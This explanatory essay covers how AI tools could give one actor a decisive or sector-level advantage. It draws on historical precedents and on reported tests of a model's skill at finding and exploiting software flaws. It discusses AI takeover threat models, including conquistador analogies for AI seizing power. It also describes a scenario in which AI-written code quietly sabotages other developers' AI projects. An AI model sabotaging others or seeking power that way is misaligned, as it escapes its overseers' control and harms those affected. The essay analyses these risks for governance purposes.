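# AI tools that give one actor a decisive advantage: misuse risks and how to govern them

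## What it means for an AI tool to give one actor a decisive advantage

An artificial intelligence (AI) tool gives one actor a decisive advantage when it performs an important task so much better than other available tools that others can no longer compete with its holder or defend themselves. The holder might be a developer, a company, a criminal group or a state. Suppose one firm has a program that finds the exploitable flaws in a bank's software in an afternoon, while the best human teams need months. The firm could sell repairs, but it could also break into every bank that runs the software. Until someone else built a comparable program, the banks would have to rely on much slower human teams to defend themselves. The difference between what the firm can do with its tools and what others can do with theirs is called a capability gap.

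The idea of a decisive advantage grew out of writing about machines far more intelligent than people. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. The usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most of the literature since then concerns AI that beats people at nearly everything. A tool that excels at one job raises a smaller version of the same worry, which people can check against past events.

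### Domination, catastrophe and control of one field

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the fears that an American lead in AI could raise abroad, adds that the holder must be able to keep the position indefinitely. Pimpale wants a test that is easier to apply. The actor must be able, alone, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. Willingness matters because a weapon that killed nearly everyone might serve a terrorist group's aims but would be useless to a democracy. A state would pass this test if it could find and disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons before any were launched, and then forbid the rivals to rebuild.

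Many disasters would take less power than world domination. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore introduced the *major strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, meaning serious damage worldwide and ten million or more deaths. A small group could use an AI tool to start a pandemic that killed that many people, yet be unable to rule afterwards. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, domination can be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the would-be ruler may also have to be safe from every later attack. Bostrom and Sotala both had in mind an AI acting for itself, but the terms also apply to people who control one.

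Neither term fits a firm that can beat every competitor in one industry, or a gang that can get into any hospital's computers. These actors have a *sector advantage*, which is a lead large enough that rivals or defenders in one field cannot effectively compete or resist while it lasts. A trading firm whose program predicts prices a little earlier than anyone else's would have one if other firms lost money whenever they traded against it, even though nobody would die and no government would fall.

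These measure different things (power over the world, deaths, standing in a field), so they are not small, medium and large versions of the same thing. For example, a company could dominate drug design for a decade without endangering anyone, and a cult that poses no competition to drug companies could kill millions with the wrong tool.

### Turchin's argument that narrow AI could be enough

Bostrom's scenario requires superintelligence. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* loosens that requirement by pointing to "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or biological warfare, that could appear anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence. Narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking search results and playing chess as examples. An AI with only the abilities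 needed to do enormous harm would still be worrying, even if it were stupid otherwise.

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) argues that narrow AI systems could deliver world domination, most probably to the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. Codebreaking would let one side read the other's secrets, as the machines that broke the German Enigma cipher did. Surveillance systems could combine huge stores of data to locate an enemy's weapons or predict what its people will do. A planning program might find a winning first strike, if someone could turn nuclear strategy into a formal game like Go. Narrow AI in engineering could make missiles, drones or biological weapons cheaper and deadlier. Turchin thinks a decisive advantage would require several of these together, and that only the United States and China have the money and determination to assemble them. Unusually for this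 literature, the essay recommends such domination, in which the winning state would use its lead to police the world and prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

The planning route looks weakest. Turchin concedes that a perfect model of the world is unlikely without general AI, and a strategy that wins against an imperfect model may lose against a real submarine fleet. The essay also places most of what it describes in Sotala's category rather than Bostrom's, which is hard to square with its main claim. I think it supports, at most, a case for very large advantages within one sector, intelligence work, with domination a remote possibility beyond that.

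Two of Turchin's side remarks have held up better than the main thesis. The first is that any such lead would be temporary, perhaps lasting no more than a year. A holder who expects to lose the lead has a reason to use it early, and Turchin adds that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and possibly more violent its use. The second is that a holder may not know whether its lead is decisive, because rivals hide their abilities or exaggerate them, as the Soviet Union did in 1947 when it hinted that the atomic secret was no longer secret. Codebreaking is a partial exception. An enemy that keeps using a cipher you can read probably has no comparable codebreaking of its own, or it would have switched to a harder one.

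### Single-field leads from general-purpose models

Recent leads have come from general-purpose models rather than the specialised systems that Turchin imagined agencies building for each purpose. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, some far better than others, and its developer may find after training that it has become exceptional at one of them. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the best-known case, on security tasks. Its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

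An AI capability that emerges from general-purpose training is harder for outsiders to detect than one developed in a dedicated project. A rival can watch for the codebreakers that a codebreaking project needs, but the same training runs that make a general-purpose model better at spreadsheets can also make it good at breaking into computers. Rivals may also close the gap without trying, since their own next model may gain the skill in the same way.

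People can have access to a model without having access to all its abilities. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. In Fable 5, another Anthropic model, filters detect requests for that kind of work and pass them to Opus 4.8, so users get roughly the older model's hacking ability. A developer can therefore sell a model to the public while keeping its strongest skill in one field for itself or chosen customers.

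### Winning and doing damage

A superior tool might let its holder outcompete everyone or cause large-scale damage, and writers often conflate the two. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, separates them. It lists misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, and economic disruption by an AI that only takes part peacefully in the economy. Such disruption can still put people out of work or concentrate wealth to an extreme degree, and it may call for taxes or new competition rules even though it involves no misuse.

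An actor misuses the lead an AI tool gives it when it wins by acts that would be wrong with any tool, such as breaking into a competitor's systems, deceiving buyers or rigging a price, or when it uses that lead against those who could take it away, including regulators, courts and voters. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, but that definition is too broad here, because any firm that sets out to take a rival's customers intends the rival some harm. One of Sotala's scenarios shows how a company might drift into misuse without any executive having to decide to break the law. Google follows a strategy AI's advice on product launches and grows very powerful. Later, code that the AI wrote, and that people find hard to understand, quietly sabotages other people's AI projects.

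The risk also depends on how many actors have the tool. Amodei's account of how AI could be misused for destruction assumes that anyone can rent a very capable AI, so no one has a monopoly. He argues that the people able to cause mass death today are mostly highly trained, with careers and a great deal to lose, and that few of them want to. A tool that gives anyone the skill breaks that link between ability and restraint. The relevant measure in this case is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the AI tool than with the other means available. For a monopoly, it is the gap between the holder and everyone else.

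Measures that reduce one risk from these tools can increase another. Giving many people access to a tool ends one actor's monopoly but increases the number of people who could abuse it, while restricting access has the opposite effects. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* notes a similar tension between stopping terrorists and preventing the surveillance built for that purpose from gradually spreading to other uses.

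### The balance between attack and defence

Whether a given tool is dangerous depends on the defences against it. Sotala argues that, for biological weapons, the level of offensive skill that poses a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. The general term for this is the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources attackers need to do harm with those defenders need to prevent it.

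In computer security, the balance between attackers and defenders is unsettled. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a defender must find and fix them all to guarantee safety. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender may notice any of them, according to an October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. The gap shows part of the defenders' problem, since a flaw remains exploitable until someone fixes it.

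*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers some evidence that attackers have no automatic advantage when both sides have similar AI agents and face the same constraints. In its experiment, agents competed in contests where each side attacked the other's machines while keeping its own services running. Even when defence counted only if those services stayed available, the difference between defenders' success and attackers' success at getting in was not statistically significant. This does not prove the two are equal, and the contests did not include real-world delays, such as a hospital having to wait weeks to install a patch.

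A capability gap can leave defenders less able to use AI than their attackers. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes organisations with old systems and little money that face AI-assisted attackers but cannot adopt AI defences. It makes the same point about countries that cannot get the best models because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision. Even with equal access, one side may benefit more. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that attack and defence may draw on different skills, so one model may mostly help people find flaws and another may mostly help them write fixes.

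### Five premises and five questions

Put together, the argument that an AI tool could give one actor a decisive advantage, in the world or in one field, has five premises:

1. The tool gives its holder a large lead at a task that matters.
2. Few others have the tool or anything as good.
3. The lead lasts long enough to use.
4. The holder can turn it into results in the world.
5. The checks that would normally restrain the holder fail.

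The five premises can be checked against any real case by asking how large the lead was, who else had it, how long it lasted, whether it changed outcomes in the world, and what could still stop its holder. The argument needs all five to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true about one time in six. They are not independent, because a larger lead takes longer to close and is easier to exploit, but the calculation shows why a striking test score alone is weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

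The main reason to doubt that one actor's lead would be large enough to be decisive is that AI improves in small steps. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes capability as a series of numbered levels. An actor at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. If so, an actor gains little by reaching a particular level first, because its advantage depends on how far behind the next competitor is.

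Commercial incentives weigh against the second premise. In a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when more people use it. War is the obvious exception, though even then allies tend to share. Grace gives the example of writing, whose inventor would probably have been foolish to hoard it and seek power alone.

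The standard objection to the idea of a lasting lead is that AI capabilities spread to competitors. Grace's summary of Bostrom puts the historical gap between leading projects and their followers at a few months to a few years. Competitors can develop a substitute, steal the model, or train their own on its answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies were generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, though only level five would keep out a determined major state. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are less than a year behind closed ones. Still, a lead might widen if AI speeds up AI research, and even a lead of a year could leave ample time for a harmful act that takes only an afternoon.

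Physical bottlenecks are a reason to doubt the fourth premise. Intelligence alone does not enrich uranium or build drones, and Pimpale adds that new weapons require costly experiments and may fail when an army tries to combine them with what it already has. Christiano calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader of the guide, posting as diegocaleiro, objected that the team need not match the whole economy if it picks the right part of it. That objection is much stronger for sector advantages, because the same team would need only a twenty-fold gain to match a field that spends $20 billion a year. The bottlenecks also vary by weapon. According to Pimpale, a cyberweapon needs only a computer, while a nuclear weapon needs rare material and a biological weapon needs a laboratory.

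The main objection to the last premise is retaliation. A country under attack may still be able to launch some of its missiles, and Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to plunder the world. Pimpale's distinction between public and covert capabilities shows when the threat of retaliation fails to protect a country. A state can announce a public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, and get its way by threatening to use it. A covert capability works only while it is secret, so its holder must use it to benefit, and a victim who cannot tell who attacked cannot retaliate. Fear of retaliation can also fail to stop other countries from attacking the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the word "trampling" for a state using a decisive lead to end another country's existence, which foreign governments may fear. A government that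 expects this has a motive to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first, even if it has misjudged the lead.

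## Earlier cases of one side holding a superior tool

Several of these premises can be tested on past events. Writers on AI have looked for precedents in the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, wartime codebreaking, and the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. A hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of before 2017 is a closer match in one respect, because it was software that anyone with a copy could use.

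### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Christiano's productivity calculation assumes a small team has to outcompete the whole world. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that conquerors have won with far less strength than that would take. The essay is about an AI that seizes power for itself, but its examples are small groups of people with somewhat better tools than their opponents.

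Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and absorbed the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and they defeated 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

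Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons.

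Kokotajlo attributes these victories to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. The Spaniards had already conquered other peoples, and they learned from one another. According to Kokotajlo's follow-up, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says conquest is mostly a matter of persuading people to obey. A small force wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next.

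The technological edge was probably larger than Kokotajlo says. In his follow-up, he ranks horses as the most important Spanish advantage, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns. Europeans had used horses and steel since ancient times, but the Aztecs had neither, and they had no time to learn how to stop a cavalry charge. The small fleet that the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been indispensable. However, some Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good. Albuquerque's opponents were much closer to him in technology on land, but few ships in the Indian Ocean could stand up to a Portuguese warship.

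Disease is the most common alternative explanation. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and, according to PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs*, cut its population by 40% in a year. Historians have disagreed about how deadly the epidemic was. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) discusses a revisionist article by Francis Brooks that called it "a mild attack". The epidemic also killed Cortés's allies, and he had controlled the emperor for months before it arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his argument might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading more history. He puts Cortés's chance of winning without the epidemic at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%.

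The relative numbers support Kokotajlo's argument, since an empire that outnumbers its invaders a thousand to one still outnumbers them a hundred to one after losing 90% of its people. But an epidemic that kills rulers and commanders can also destroy an army's ability to act together. Albuquerque's victories are better evidence because no epidemic contributed to them.

The objection from local allies is stronger. The historian Matthew Restall points out in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. Most of the others were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many were subjects of the empire. When the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in June 1521, tens of thousands of these allies went home. They came back in July, once the defenders were retreating. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in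 *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the city-state of Tlaxcala supplied experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a refuge. Its leaders expected the sort of empire they knew, which taxed its subjects but let them govern themselves.

Kokotajlo can fairly reply that Cortés won by recruiting these people, but that makes the case evidence of how a newcomer can exploit a divided society, and much weaker evidence of what a superior tool can do. The conquest also took longer than its famous date, August 1521, suggests. Restall argues that about a thousand Spaniards could not have controlled Mexico then, and counts another 26 years of military campaigns.

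The examples may also have been chosen because they succeeded. Kokotajlo argues that three such conquests from one small region within a generation can't be a coincidence, and he had predicted that a third example existed before he found Albuquerque. When a listener asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same equipment as Cortés, but the expedition failed and only four of them reached Mexico City, eight years later.

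Albuquerque was also defeated at Aden, one of the ports he needed to control the Red Sea. Its defenders repelled 1,700 Portuguese and 800 Indian soldiers in March 1513, so Kokotajlo is wrong that Albuquerque had completed his plan by that year. A commenter on the follow-up adds that the Portuguese achieved little in China or Japan, and that the Spaniards did worse against the Maya, who were more fragmented than the Aztecs and had no single emperor to kidnap. The usefulness of a moderate lead seems to depend heavily on whether the target has one point whose capture gives control of the rest.

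### What reading Enigma gave the Allies

During the Second World War the German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a cipher machine whose settings they normally changed every day. Polish mathematicians had first broken it in 1932, and they gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed electromechanical machines called bombes, which tested possible settings much faster than people could. The work needed a large organisation as well as mathematics, and by early 1945 about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park.

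The clearest benefit came in the Atlantic. From mid-1941 the British could read many of the orders sent to German submarines, and they steered convoys around them. In February 1942 the submarines switched to a version of Enigma with an extra rotor, and for about ten months Bletchley Park could read almost none of their traffic. It could read the messages again only after British sailors took documents from a sinking submarine. Even at sea the advantage was not all on one side, because German codebreakers were meanwhile reading a cipher the Allies used for their convoys.

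That ten-month blackout shows why secrecy mattered so much. The Germans could end Britain's lead without a codebreaking organisation of their own if they suspected the truth and changed their machines. The British therefore showed decrypts to very few commanders and invented other explanations for how they got their information. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, for example, they might send a reconnaissance plane over it so that the ships' crews would think the plane had found them. German investigators looked into suspicious losses more than once and concluded each time that Enigma was secure.

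Secrecy also limited how the Allies could use the information, because every use risked exposing the source. Some of the information did not help. The British commander on Crete knew from decrypts that a German airborne invasion was coming in May 1941, yet the Germans took the island in under two weeks. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought that codebreaking had shortened the war by two years or more. That estimate depends on what the Allies would have done without codebreaking, which nobody can check. Even if it is right, codebreaking helped a coalition that already had large armies and great industrial capacity.

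### Ciphers that governments understood first

The postwar agencies also had secret leads in the mathematics of ciphers. These leads are easier to measure than wartime ones because academics later discovered and published the same ideas.

In one case, IBM designed a cipher for a bank that wanted to encrypt messages from its cash machines. The cipher became an American national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. Coppersmith, one of the designers, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they had known since 1974 about a powerful code-breaking technique now called differential cryptanalysis.

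The technique compares two messages that differ in a known way. At each step the cipher combines both messages with the same secret key, which doesn't change the difference between them, just as adding the same number to two others doesn't change the gap. The cipher then scrambles the results using lookup tables. Some differences come out of these tables more often than others, and with enough pairs of messages an analyst can work out the key from the pattern. IBM chose its tables to make such patterns rare. Against DES, the attack needs more than 100 trillion messages that the attacker has chosen and got the target to encrypt.

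After talks with the NSA, IBM did not publish its reasons for choosing those tables, because they would have revealed the technique. Coppersmith says this would have weakened an American advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the idea in 1988, and the method appeared in print in 1990, ending a lead of about 16 years. During that time, everyone who used DES, including foreigners, benefited from the secret knowledge, while designers elsewhere produced ciphers that the attack broke once it became public. The public record does not show how many messages the NSA read this way. The silence also led many people to suspect that the unexplained tables hid a deliberate weakness.

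Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had a shorter lead in a more important technology, public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. Much of the internet's security now relies on it. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* dates Ellis's proposal of the idea to 1970. According to Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Cocks worked out what was essentially the RSA system in 1973, and Williamson found a close relative of the Diffie–Hellman method in 1974. The NSA credits the 1973 system to Ellis instead. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their discovery in 1976, and the inventors of RSA followed in 1977. None of them knew of the secret work, which GCHQ revealed only in December 1997. Diffie has accepted that GCHQ made the discovery independently, as Times Higher Education's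 *Going to war over prime numbers* reports.

GCHQ had public-key cryptography several years before others did, but this lead changed almost nothing because the agency was not the kind of organisation that needed it. Schneier argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed its significance. An army can distribute keys down its chain of command, and its soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, as businesses and private citizens constantly do. GCHQ also did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

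People who have worked in cryptography sometimes put the NSA 20 or 30 years ahead of universities. The documented leads are shorter: about 16 years for differential cryptanalysis and three or four for working public-key systems. But this comparison is biased because it leaves out any technique that is still secret.

### The American atomic monopoly

The American atomic monopoly was a less decisive strategic advantage than it first appears. From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country that had built an atomic bomb, and it had used two against Japanese cities. The Soviet Union still consolidated its control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though the planes could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade continued until the following May, by which time an airlift had made it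 pointless.

Part of the explanation is that the monopoly was much smaller than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and crews needed many hours to assemble each one. Only a few dozen planes could deliver them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers, chaired by General Hubert Harmon, studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

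Some people argued for using the atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and to carry out the threat if necessary. They reasoned that a later war, with atomic bombs on both sides, would be far worse than an immediate one. Similar calls continued after the first Soviet test. In 1950 the US Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for making one in public.

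The argument was coherent, but it assumed an ability that the United States didn't have. To keep its monopoly by force, it would have had to find the Soviet bomb project, destroy it and then prevent anyone from rebuilding it, presumably by occupying or inspecting a vast country for decades. American intelligence didn't know how far the project had got. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought a Soviet bomb was most likely in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Many officials also found a surprise attack morally unacceptable. Truman said in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

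The alternative was to give up the monopoly by agreement. In March 1946 a group led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Any national uranium plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

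The Baruch Plan broke down over which side would have to trust the other first. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working, but the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and give up its own project before then. The Soviet Union also expected the Americans and their friends to have a majority in the authority that would run the system. It proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before settling the details of control, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

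Better diplomacy might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, months before the plan existed, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Soviet spies inside the American project had already supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which the first Soviet bomb copied. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which is largely why their first bomb took four years even though they had the design.

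The monopoly also pushed allies into building their own bombs. British scientists had helped with the wartime project, but an American law of August 1946 cut Britain off from further information. The British government decided a few months later to make its own bomb and tested one in 1952.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows operating system. The NSA reportedly used it for at least five years to gather foreign intelligence, without telling Microsoft about the flaw. This gave the agency an unusual sector advantage, because the owners of the affected computers could not defend against a flaw they didn't know about. The agency's own security kept everyone else from having the program.

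The NSA learned that it had lost EternalBlue and warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it obtained the tool.

WannaCry, which spread on 12 May, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. British hospitals turned away patients and cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The damage might have been much worse if a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not found a way to stop the spread within hours. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

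NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its targets were in Ukraine, but it spread to multinational companies that did business there, and paying the ransom could not recover the data it destroyed. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug company Merck about $870 million. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. The leak does not account for all of this damage, because NotPetya had other ways of spreading and could infect some computers that had Microsoft's fix installed.

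Within weeks of the leak, North Korea, Russia and ordinary criminals had access to a tool that one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies had kept to itself for years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. The comparison understates the problem, because the tool, unlike a missile, can be copied and used repeatedly.

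The warning to Microsoft did help, because owners had almost two months to install the fix before WannaCry, and those who did were safe from that attack. Many had not installed it because they ran old systems, could not interrupt their work or did not know that the update was urgent. It is hard to say whether the NSA should have disclosed the flaw years earlier. Former officials have defended the intelligence it produced as extremely valuable, but that intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the damage. The people harmed by the leak, though, had no part in the decision to risk keeping the flaw secret.

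Using a secret tool can also let others copy it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published their versions. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools from traces of an NSA attack.

### Where copying changes the comparison

The atomic monopoly suggests that a huge technical lead can fail to produce political control, and that its holder may face pressure to strike before the lead ends. But it is a poor guide to timing when the tool is software. Each bomb needed scarce material and a plane to carry it, so the United States could not use its lead quickly. The holder of a hacking program can attack thousands of targets on the same day. So can a thief, because a stolen program works at once, whereas Soviet spies delivered a design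 that still required years of industrial work. American planes also detected radioactive traces of the Soviet test within days, while the owner of a copied program may never notice the theft because the original stays in place.

AI would also be harder to control internationally than nuclear weapons. The Acheson–Lilienthal group could build its plan around uranium, which is mined in a limited number of places. Copying a program requires no such material. Inspectors could perhaps watch the data centres that train the largest AI models, since these are conspicuous, but that would not help them find a finished model that someone had already taken elsewhere.

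EternalBlue is the best evidence that one side's lead can become a threat to everyone, but it differs from an AI model in two ways. First, EternalBlue exploited one flaw, which a single update closed. A model that is good at finding flaws can look for the next one, so updating Windows would not end its holder's lead. Bletchley Park similarly had to work out new Enigma settings every day, and sometimes broke it again after the Germans changed the machine. Second, EternalBlue ran on ordinary computers, while the largest AI models need expensive specialised hardware. This would slow down a criminal who stole one, though probably not a major state.

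The Enigma and DES cases show that an organisation can keep a copyable idea secret for years if few people have it and they guard it well. A developer can do the same by keeping its model on its own computers and letting customers see only the answers, much as IBM sold the security its secret technique provided without revealing the technique. But secrecy gives little protection against independent discovery, which ended the leads in both differential cryptanalysis and public-key cryptography.

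The conquistadors are the weakest of the four precedents for a lead based on software, because their equipment was hard to copy. Their success does support the idea that a small group can win by exploiting other people's quarrels, without matching the combined strength of its opponents. But Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies could not copy a horse and had no quick way to make steel. If they had been able to reproduce all his equipment overnight, they would have had much less reason to share the victory with him. An AI developer faces that problem whenever it considers giving allies the model itself.

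## Claude Mythos Preview: a hacking capability that one company held first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find new flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them, with little human help. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public and instead gave about 50 organisations access, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

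Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that Anthropic had accidentally published a draft blog post in March that called Claude Mythos Preview far ahead of any other AI model in hacking. Shares in seven security companies then fell by 5 to 11%, because investors worried that such models would reduce demand for ordinary security products.

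### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A flaw is a *zero-day* when the software's developer doesn't know about it and so has had no days to fix it. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 100 characters but never checks how many a user has typed. Someone who notices the mistake has found a vulnerability, but typing a longer name may only crash the program. Turning the crash into control of the machine can take far more work, because modern systems have protections that contain such errors. Code that takes control this way is called an exploit, and a good one may have to combine several flaws.

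Attackers need to find flaws and write exploits for them, while defenders can often manage with only finding them. A developer who knows where a mistake is can usually correct it without an exploit. A leap in writing exploits is therefore worse for defenders than a leap in finding flaws. It still helps them, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows which repairs are urgent.

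### Anthropic's own tests

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how the company tested the model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access and gave the model a short instruction that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where the program might fail and ran it to check. If the model found a flaw, it wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies of the model worked on different parts of the program, and a final copy filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial.

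Within weeks the team had found thousands of flaws that it considered serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

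Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. When both models tried to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for a serious exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The model did not always succeed. For instance, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart but could not build a working exploit for it.

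Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and any change to the document changes the hash. Once Anthropic releases a report, readers can use the hash to confirm that the company had it in April, but until then they can't use the hash to judge whether the flaw is real or how much it matters.

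### What outside tests measured

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model two kinds of task. The first was a set of separate challenges, each requiring a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. In May it tested a newer version of the model and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

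University researchers built two harder tests of exploit-writing. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, all since fixed, in Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitGym covers 898 fixed flaws in a wider range of software, with a two-hour limit and some standard protections switched off. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports both sets of results. Anthropic ran its own models on these tests, and the creators of ExploitBench checked the transcripts.

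| Test | Attempts | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
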